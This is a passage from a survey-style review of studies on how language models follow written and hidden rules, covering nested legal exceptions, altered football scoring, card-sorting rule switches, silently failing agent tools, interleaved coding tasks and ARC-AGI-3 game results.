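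Yu and colleagues left nearly all of the underlying model's weights unchanged, so the model could probably already apply many of these rules but wasn't finding them. However, accuracy rose much less than lookup did, which suggests that applying the rules was also difficult. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different settings.

Models have a similar problem in dialogues with far fewer rules. In a test that Kutomanov reviews, three models received up to six requirements scattered over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share they followed by 22.3 points on average.

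### Rules with exceptions

Exceptions are a common kind of contextual rule, and they can have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on such chains of exceptions in 225 scenarios. The paper comes from the company Aethis and compares the models with Aethis's own rule engine, so the company has a commercial interest in the models doing badly.

The scenarios include an invented law on spacecraft crews:

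- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from this.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies under the last rule. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. Simpson and colleagues think the failing models treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age.

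They reran many of the tests in April. The construction column in the table covers a set of insurance scenarios with up to five successive exceptions to one exclusion. The April version of that set had 16 extra scenarios.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Construction, March | Construction, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | — | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | — | 100% | — | 100% |
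| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 98.5% | — | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 88.2% | — | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | — | — | — |

GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored 100% on 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, where applicants can qualify in several ways but the exceptions are less deeply nested than in the spacecraft scenarios. Deep nesting therefore seems to have caused the difficulty, at least in March. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of nesting, because the team wrote some of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed.

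The errors in March were also unlike the random slips that the baseline assumes. Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios, and when Simpson and colleagues ran each of these ten times, it got all 70 answers wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped. They then told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. It wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it now wrongly accepted 20 others, including someone with 499 of the required 500 hours, and its overall score fell to 65%.

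By April, Opus 4.6 was failing only one spacecraft scenario. Chance alone can't explain the improvement. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model had changed while its name stayed the same. They may be right, but their own software could also be the cause. An earlier version of it had cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and marked them wrong, so the model scored 3 out of 11 on a set of exception chains instead of 7.

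A similar problem probably explains a finding that they withdrew. They had reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 on the same set at a low reasoning setting and 10 out of 11 at its default setting, which seemed to show that nested exceptions require a lot of reasoning. When they repeated the test, the model scored 11 out of 11 at the low setting, and none of their saved scripts could reproduce the original result.

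They also wrote 20 harder construction scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at the low setting and 19 at the default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. These gaps of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the models, but all three imperfect runs failed the same scenario. In it, an early condition blocks the insurance claim, so a later clause that restores cover for large projects never applies. The models allowed the claim anyway.

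The rule engine scored 100% throughout, as it would whenever it ran correctly, because the answer key came from the same rules. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks by other researchers. When Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules, they got 94.8% right. Opus 4.7 alone got 92.6%. GPT-5.4 got only 63%, but Simpson and colleagues attribute most of its errors to the prompt format.

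### Familiar games with unfamiliar rules

A simple written rule may still be hard for a model to follow if it contradicts what the model has learned. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a football penalty shootout. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and says who won. In altered versions, a team scores by missing the net, the lowest score wins, teams earn ice cream or cars instead of points, or players shoot the net at the ball. All versions require the same counting, so a drop in accuracy can't come from extra steps.

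Fourteen models played each version 100 times. The table shows average scores for prompts without worked examples. The price groups contain models without reasoning training.

| Group | Normal rules | Misses score | Net and ball swapped | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheap models | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Seven more expensive models | 93.7% | 84.6% | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

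Scoring by misses caused most of the difficulty, with Google's Gemma 2 27B falling from 81% to 48%. Swapping the net and the ball made little difference, and neither did playing for ice cream. If the two changes in the last column lowered scores independently, the expensive models would score about 84%. They scored 83%, so combining two unfamiliar rules was barely harder than following the harder one alone.

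Most models did worse after seeing three correctly solved examples. Part of this drop comes from the design, because Albright and colleagues drew both the examples and the test question from the half of the questions that models had found hardest. But harder questions can't explain the drop in the two reasoning models, which had answered every question correctly without examples. With examples, they averaged 99% under normal rules and 91% under the inverted rule, where misses scored. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unused to the question-and-answer format. This might explain a general decline, but not why it was so much larger under the inverted rule. The examples seem to have made the reasoning models more likely to fall back on the rules of ordinary football.

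### Comparing the kinds of rule

It is tempting to rank these kinds of rule by difficulty, but the researchers tested them on very different models:

| Kind of rule | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Independent word replacements | GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 |
| Words to include in one report | 20 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rules to find in a large pool | Models including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 |
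| Nested exceptions | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and other OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Familiar game, altered rules | 12 models without reasoning training and two open-weight reasoning models |

Scores are higher on nested exceptions than on swapping one noun for another, even though nested exceptions should be harder. This is presumably because the models tested on them are newer. A proper comparison would give one model the same number of rules in independent, interacting and nested forms, but none of these tests does that. They also don't include GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

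## Do models notice when the rule changes partway through?

The written rules in the last section stayed the same throughout each task. Since the 1940s, psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people cope with hidden rule changes, and several research groups have now adapted the test for language models.

### How the card-sorting test works

The player sees four key cards, each with one to four identical symbols in a single colour. They might show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The test then runs like this:

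1. The examiner deals a new card, say two red crosses, and the player matches it to a key card. It matches the red triangle by colour, the green stars by number and the yellow crosses by shape.
2. The examiner says only whether the match is right. If the hidden rule is colour, the red triangle is the right choice.
3. The player sorts more cards and finds the rule by elimination.
4. After a fixed run of correct answers, often ten, the examiner changes the rule without saying so.
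5. The player sorts the next card by the old rule, usually gets it wrong, and has to start looking for the new rule.

The test separates two errors that a simple count of wrong answers would combine. Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape. A player who keeps matching by colour after the examiner has rejected it is perseverating, which means giving too little weight to being wrong. Another player might find the shape rule, get several cards right, and then match one by number although the rule is still shape. Psychologists call this *failure to maintain set*.

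Perseveration counts can be misleading. Some scoring systems include the first mistake after a silent rule change, even though it is almost unavoidable. A low count can also be a bad sign, because a player who never finds a rule can't keep following it after it changes.

### Why early studies disagreed

The early results seem to contradict each other. In *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, Kennedy and Nowak (2024) found that some models could do two tasks in separate conversations but couldn't switch between them within one, while other models switched without trouble. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe adapting to new rules as a continuing weakness of language models, but the evidence they cite is Kennedy and Nowak's workshop paper, which is now old.

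De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) report more pessimistic findings in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. The models they tested usually beat typical human scores for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. But better working memory did not go with better results on other tests of mental control or on problem-solving benchmarks. From this, de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble suppressing automatic responses and adapting when information changes. They conclude that reasoning models often do not fully make up for such weaknesses, but may do so in future.

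Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave the 64-card version of the test to three models and to 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35. The models saw the cards either as pictures or as written descriptions, and either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. None of the three is a reasoning model, so any chain of thought came from the prompt. Each model took the test ten times per condition. The table shows the average number of rules completed, each of which required sorting ten cards in a row correctly. People averaged 4.7.

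| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, direct answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text, direct answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pictures, chain of thought | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, chain of thought | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The models therefore reached the "human-level" result only with a chain of thought, and two of them also needed the cards as text. When the models answered directly, they performed very poorly.

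The direct-answer runs with text show perseveration particularly clearly. Judging by the published averages and their spread, 12 of these 30 runs completed one rule and none completed two. In those 12 runs, 40 to 55 cards remained on average after the rule changed, and the models kept following the old rule for about 65% of them, so they were not just slow to react.

With text input and a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.3 perseverative errors while completing five rules, compared with about 6.9 for people. About five of the model's errors were the nearly unavoidable mistakes that follow each change, so it usually dropped the old rule as soon as it had evidence against it.

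The models may have read about this famous test during training. To check, Hao and colleagues invented a version about alien planetary systems, in which the player sorts by type of orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were very similar, so the models were not relying on familiar wording. But the new version kept the same structure, with three attributes and an unannounced rule change after ten correct answers, so a model that had learned the test's general pattern could still have recognised it.

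The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Hao and colleagues also found that models can be very inflexible. The papers differ mainly over how far reasoning fixes this inflexibility. Hao and colleagues have strong evidence that reasoning fixes it on this test, but they tested only three models, all now well out of date.

### Ten newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its benchmark, NeuroCognition, combines card sorting with matrix puzzles and a memory game. In the easy version of card sorting, the rule is to sort by colour, shape or number, and the model has to complete six rules within 64 guesses. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule, and the model has to complete eight rules within 96 guesses.

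The rule changes after five correct answers in a row. A player's score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took, or zero if the player never completed it, and the final score is the average over all the rules. A perfect score of 1 is hardly possible. A player who misses the first card after a change and then immediately finds the new rule needs six guesses, which scores 0.83. Trying one wrong rule first lowers the score to 0.71.

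Eleven people averaged 0.782 when they had to remember their earlier moves, and 0.838 when the screen showed them. Models always receive the full history, so 0.838 is the fairer comparison. The table gives the scores for each version and uses the human scores from the sessions with history.

| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
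| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.776 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.336 | 0.209 |
| o4-mini | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.347 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.108 | 0.083 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.300 | 0.095 | 0.191 | 0.064 |
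| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.071 |

At least in text, most of the ten models clearly notice that the rule has changed. On the easy text version, eight of them came reasonably close to people and chose a rule that feedback had already eliminated on fewer than 3% of the turns when they could have. Small differences mean little, though, because each model's score averages only three runs and the people were all between 18 and 29.

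Replacing text with pictures lowered models' scores much more than people's. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.841 to 0.107 on the same easy task, while people scored almost the same either way. A model that can switch rules in text but not in pictures may well be misreading the cards. If so, some errors that look like drift may come from applying the right rule to the wrong colour or shape.

The text results distinguish the two errors more clearly. GLM-4.5V found the first rule of the hard version in about seven guesses, and it never drifted from a rule after getting three answers in a row right. But it completed only three of the eight rules, and on 68% of the relevant turns it chose a rule that feedback had already eliminated. Its errors were almost all perseveration. A single extra attribute was enough to cause them, since the same model scored 0.773 on the easy version. Qwen3-VL-235B has a more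 general problem, because it needed an average of 43 guesses to complete even the first rule of the easy text version, before any rule change.

Haznitrama and colleagues also added notes to each turn that listed the model's recent guesses and the feedback on them. This tended to help with card sorting, but the improvement was not statistically significant on either the easy or the hard picture version (*p* = 0.14 and 0.052).

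The memory game gives some support to the idea that models have strong memory but weak control. The player opens boxes to find tokens, which move to a new box every time the player finds one. On the hard text version, people scored 0.838 without the history in front of them and 0.970 with it, so most of their mistakes had come from forgetting. With the same history, o4-mini scored 0.811 and GLM-4.6V scored 0.574, so these two models had the information they needed but did not use it properly. Not every model has this weakness, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.000.

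### Reasoning switched on and off

All ten models used a chain of thought for card sorting, so the scores don't show how much it contributed. Haznitrama and colleagues compared reasoning switched on and off in only four models, and only on matrix puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver works out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid from the patterns in the rows and columns.

The models did consistently better without reasoning when they solved text puzzles by choosing from eight answers (*p* = 0.021). Reasoning made no clear difference when they wrote the missing text themselves (*p* = 0.83) or chose from eight pictures (*p* = 0.173). Haznitrama and colleagues think long chains of thought gave the wrong options more chance to mislead the model.

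There are other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast sometimes reasoned for so long on these puzzles that they ran out of space for an answer, so they may have lost marks even when their reasoning was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has no setting to turn reasoning off, so the researchers had to tell it to answer immediately, and it may still have reasoned internally.

The matrix puzzles show that reasoning can hurt on some kinds of task. But they have no feedback or rule changes, so they don't contradict Hao and colleagues, who found that chain of thought helped enormously in card sorting.

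### Did the models know that a change was coming?

What the player knows about the test matters a great deal. Haznitrama and colleagues never told models when the rule would change, but they did explain that a wrong answer meant "you either made a mistake or the rule has changed". They also told models to keep the same rule while their answers were correct, and to look for a new one if they thought the rule had changed. The people taking the test knew that the rule would change periodically.

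A model can therefore do well by following this advice. It still has to interpret the feedback and work out the new rule, but it does not have to realise by itself that the rule might change. Few situations outside a laboratory come with such a warning. For example, someone whose usual route to work is suddenly blocked has to realise without help that the old plan no longer works.

### When tools silently stop working

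Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied hidden changes without such a warning. An *agent* is a language model that can act by calling software tools, and its *harness* is the software that supplies its inputs, keeps its history and carries out those actions. Ye's agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns with three groups of five tools. All the tools supposedly did the same job, but only one group worked at any time, and tools from the other two returned a bare failure message.

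The working group changed after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye split each run into three branches. In one, the original group started working again, in another, a group that had never worked before started working, and in the third, nothing changed. The two branches with a change split again after turn 65. The agents always had their full history, which contained no notice of a change. Ye ran this procedure 16 times for each of four models.

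#### A low score with most of the work done

Ye's measure of accuracy is based on the stretch of turns after each point where a change could happen. The share of the agent's calls that went to the working group, excluding supporting tools, is calculated for each stretch, and these shares are multiplied together. If half of the calls go to the working group in each of two stretches, the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A third such stretch lowers it to 0.125.

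An agent can score low on this measure while doing its job. A turn counts as completed if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools that the request requires and does nothing forbidden, even if it also calls broken tools. An agent that called the working group of tools and one broken group on every turn could complete every request, but its average accuracy over Ye's nine schedules would be only 0.17.

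GPT-5.5 behaved much like this, with an average accuracy of 0.14. It often called two or all three groups on the same turn. In the table, completion is the share of turns 41 to 65 that the agent completed when a group that had never worked before took over. Accuracy is averaged over all the schedules.

| Model | Completion with a new working group | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, prompt to switch after failure |
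|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 has nearly the lowest accuracy under the normal prompt but easily the highest completion rate. Between turns 41 and 65, it sent 52% of its calls to the working group both when the original group had come back and when nothing had changed. It was therefore hedging all the time, rather than simply failing to notice changes.

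Hedging did not always work. When the original group came back after turn 40 and a new group took over after turn 65, GPT-5.5 completed only 69% of the turns in the final stretch. On most of the turns it failed to complete, it called only broken groups.

The other models behaved differently. deepseek-v4-pro tended to settle on one group early in a run and stay with it. It made 86% of its calls to the working group when nothing changed after turn 40, but only 53% when the original group came back and 40% when a new one took over. Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 seemed to favor whichever group had worked first. It made 82% of its calls to the working group when the original group came back, but only 40% when nothing changed and 17% when a new one took over.

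Not all of this is perseveration. Ye points out that an agent can persevere with a group only if it had already settled on it. Some agents were still trying various groups when the rule changed.

#### Ability and default behaviour

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86, which must be close to the maximum, since an agent has to fail at least once to discover each change.

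The instruction contained no information about which tools worked or when they would change, so GPT-5.5 must already have been able to recognise a failure, find the working group and stay with it. The prompt changed the model's default behaviour, so its low score without the prompt is not evidence that it lacked the ability to switch.

The same instruction barely helped mimo-v2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15. When a new group took over, the share of turns on which it called no working tool actually rose from 34% to 44%. Either mimo-v2.5 can't carry out this policy reliably or it doesn't follow the instruction, and we can't tell which from Ye's results. A better prompt might still help, but its problem is harder to fix than GPT-5.5's, and Ye suggests it may need further training or outside control.

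The two models that benefited most also score highest on a general index of AI capability. This may reflect a real pattern, but four models are too few to establish one, and Ye ran the prompt only eight times per model.

This experiment may also help explain the good results in card sorting. Haznitrama and colleagues included advice in their prompt that is very close to the instruction Ye added, which was to keep a rule while it works and look for another when it fails. Models that switch rules easily with this advice may behave quite differently without it. The two experiments used different models and tasks, though, so this remains a guess until someone runs the card-sorting test both with and without the advice.

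The way the tools were described had a large effect too. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as complementary parts of one service or as rival providers of the same thing. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as complementary, but an average of 1.15 when they were described as rivals, and its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Google's gemini-3.5-flash-lite also called fewer groups, down from about 3.5 to 1.2, but it mostly chose a group that didn't work, and its accuracy reached only 0.04.

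Hedging isn't necessarily a mistake either. Redundant calls take time and money, but they protect against the kind of silent failure that Ye was testing. Whether an agent should hedge depends on how bad a missed task would be compared with an extra call.

### Switches that the model knows about

Earlier work may interfere with a new task even when the switch is announced. Haznitrama and colleagues checked ten models for this interference using a test by Gupta and colleagues, in which the conversation contains examples of one task, such as judging film reviews, before the model has to do another, such as answering exam questions. Eight of the ten models scored at least 0.875. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.940 and GLM-4.6V 0.938, although these two were the worst at easy card sorting in text. Across all ten models, scores on this test correlated only weakly with scores on hard card sorting in text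 (*r* = 0.24), and this correlation could easily be due to chance. Doing a new task on request therefore seems quite different from discovering that an old rule has stopped working.

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of difficult questions correctly under normal conditions but did worse as the amount of irrelevant text increased. The benchmark also covers interference from switching tasks, but the main reported effect comes from irrelevant text. Two of the smaller models got every question wrong even without distraction, so their results can't be used to measure interference. Song and colleagues cite evidence that outdated information disrupts recall of newer information far more in models than in people.

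The most realistic test of announced switches is *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 200 programming tasks from 19 software projects, each in two versions. In the uninterrupted version, the agent received the requests for the task one after another. In the interleaved version, it also worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between those requests. The same hidden tests scored both versions, and they covered only the main task.

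Each task had its own copy of the project's files, so the agent's earlier work was still there when it returned to that task. Every request named the folder to work in, so the agent could always tell which task was active. But it had to recall that task's requirements and progress from one long conversation about five tasks.

All seven combinations of model and harness did worse when the work was interleaved:

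| Model | Harness | Uninterrupted | Interleaved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (medium) | Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
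| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |

The average gap is 11.5 points, so interleaving reduced the agents' successes by about a quarter. Gemini 3.7 Flash has one of the smallest gaps, but mostly because it solved fewer tasks to begin with. It lost 22% of its successes, the same proportion as Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 was the most robust by either measure, losing only 12% of its successes.

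The gap averaged 14.9 points when the other tasks involved a different part of the project, compared with 8.1 points when they involved files in some of the same folders. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may leave the agent with useful knowledge of the code, but they haven't tested this. The two groups also contain different main tasks, so something other than the location of the other tasks may explain the difference.

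The records of individual runs show two typical problems. One agent had finished its main task but planned to gather changes from several tasks' folders instead of submitting only those for the main task. Another added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet. Both agents had noticed the switch, but they had lost track of which requirements belonged to which task, or of how much they had already done.

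Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly based on earlier runs, which would exaggerate the gap if they favoured tasks that interruptions were known to disrupt. The agents also processed between 3 and 12 times as much text in the interleaved sessions. The experiment had no equally long session on a single task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of switching from the effect of length.

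In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues built an add-on for OpenCode that picks out the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of each task's progress. The table shows the results for interleaved work.

| Model | No add-on | Relevant history only | Relevant history and summaries | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% | −1.0 |
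| GLM-5.3 | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 1.0 |

With the full add-on, both models did about as well on interleaved work as on uninterrupted work. Their uninterrupted scores hardly changed, so the add-on did not simply make them better programmers. They still had to switch between five tasks, which suggests that switching itself was not the main difficulty. Both models could do the work when given the right information, but they often failed to find it in a long, cluttered conversation.

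## What happens when models must discover the rules by acting?

In a card-sorting test, the player at least knows that the task is to match cards. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes with no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each control does and what counts as winning, then use those discoveries in later levels.

ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. The prompt for models is little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

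Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, with a 1 in 355 chance in the game ls20. Later levels add mechanics that the player must combine with the earlier ones. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI agents playing these games, explains that the levels of a game share their underlying mechanics. A rule learned on the first level should therefore still be useful on the last, unlike in card sorting, where the rule changes without warning and the old one becomes wrong.

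Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games has the same limitation as the 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2, because different people finished different games.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and deliberately made them easier than the others. The remaining games form a semi-private set and a private set of 55 each, which ARC Prize uses as it does those for ARC-AGI-2. Mixing up results from the public and semi-private games has caused much confusion.

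### How the score works

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the model's number of actions with a human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model completes the level in *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4%.

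Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

The second level has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on. These are the scores that four different players would get on a game with six levels:

| Levels completed | Actions per level | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | same as the human baseline | 4.8% |
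| Levels 1 to 3 | same as the human baseline | 28.6% |
| All six | twice the human baseline | 25.0% |
| All six | same as the human baseline | 100% |

A player who gets stuck halfway can thus outscore one who finishes the whole game clumsily. A score of 25% on ARC-AGI-2 means the model solved about a quarter of the puzzles, but on ARC-AGI-3 it could mean the model completed every level of every game. The difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks therefore doesn't measure how much harder it is for the model to discover rules by acting.

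Very low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. If every game had six levels, a model would get the same score by completing only the first level of five of the 55 semi-private games at the human pace.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, scoring 0.50%. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%) improved on it. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs of the two newer models on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

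Most often, the models learned what an action did but not how it could help them win. The game cd82 is a clear example. It shows a target picture in the top left corner and a container that the player can rotate and dip in paint. The player has to turn the container the right way and then dip it, so that the paint reproduces the target. Opus 4.7 played it like this:

1. By step 4, it knew that one action rotated the container.
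2. By step 6, it had seen that another action poured or dipped paint.
3. It never worked out that it should rotate the container first and then dip it to copy the target.

Opus scored 0% on the game despite understanding both actions. It seems to have failed to combine two rules it knew, but it may not have realised that the picture in the corner was the target. In that case, it would have had no reason to use the actions in any particular order. ARC Prize's account doesn't settle which was the problem. Telling the model the goal and letting it play again would be a simple way to find out.

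In another game, cn04, the difficulty does seem to have been understanding the goal. By step 23, Opus had found the right combination of actions, rotating a piece and then placing it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim, and mistook changes in the top row for progress.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. It mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout and wasted its moves testing ideas from that game. The models that played football with inverted scoring rules had a similar problem, since their knowledge of ordinary football interfered with their play.

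Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding its rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept its assumption and tried to fill each target by clicking on it. As with the size rule in the invented puzzle about outlines, a wrong rule had fitted everything seen so far.

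Understanding the first level correctly was sometimes not enough to complete later ones. In ar25, Opus saw by step 4 that movements were mirrored and completed the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then it began imagining rules about punching holes and never finished.

ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to come up with the right theory but less likely to stick to it. In ar25, for instance, it described the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus's errors resemble perseveration in card sorting and GPT-5.5's resemble failure to maintain set, although here the rules had not changed.

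ARC Prize does not report how often each kind of failure occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode designed to draw out more explicit descriptions. The model's official score comes from the standard test, and the explanation of its failures comes from the second run.

### Did the models lose their own reasoning?

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders give another explanation. They argue that much of the confusion came from ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

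The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. ARC Prize mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private chain of thought from one move to the next. *Compaction* summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, on the public games:

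| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | — |

The word "tripled" in OpenAI's title refers to the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. The fivefold difference between 38.3% and the official 7.8% is not a valid measure of improvement, because one score comes from easier games than the other.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. This comparison has the same problem. If the settings had also tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's score. We don't know whether they would have, or how much similar settings would have helped Opus 5.

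Bigio and Sanders also estimate from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Alberto says people reliably score above 90%, but that is hard to reconcile with how the benchmark works. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, but they score zero on every level they didn't reach, which lowers the average. If the 48% estimate is right, Sol with both settings was not very far behind the average tester on the public games.

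#### How far this explanation goes

The experiment is good evidence that the harness limited the model's performance, because the model and the games stayed the same. It also helps explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to ideas about Tetris or Pong, since a model without access to its reasons for rejecting an idea may well consider it again.

Lost reasoning is a weaker explanation for what Opus 4.7 did. In cd82, it had seen the effects of both actions within six moves, long before the harness would have deleted anything for lack of space. It might still have lost an unwritten idea about how to combine them. But in ka59, its problem was holding on to a wrong theory, which forgetting alone is unlikely to cause.

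Even with both retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games, so it had other difficulties. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so their individual contributions are unclear.

#### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize kept its harness simple because it wanted to measure how well a model copes with an unfamiliar game, and a harness can contain a lot of its human designers' intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the example of a harness from Duke University that let a model run Python code to search its own history. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

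The example only partly supports ARC Prize's conclusion that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. According to ARC Prize, researchers built these harnesses around three other games, so they had not targeted tr87. Better access to past moves seems to have helped enormously in one new game and not at all in another.

In his reply to OpenAI, as The Decoder reports it, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He called the differences between developers' settings "a potential parity issue" but was willing to accept them if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

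This seems a reasonable compromise, because a common minimal harness is better for comparing models from different developers, while testing a model with the memory it would normally have is better for finding out what it can do in practice.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

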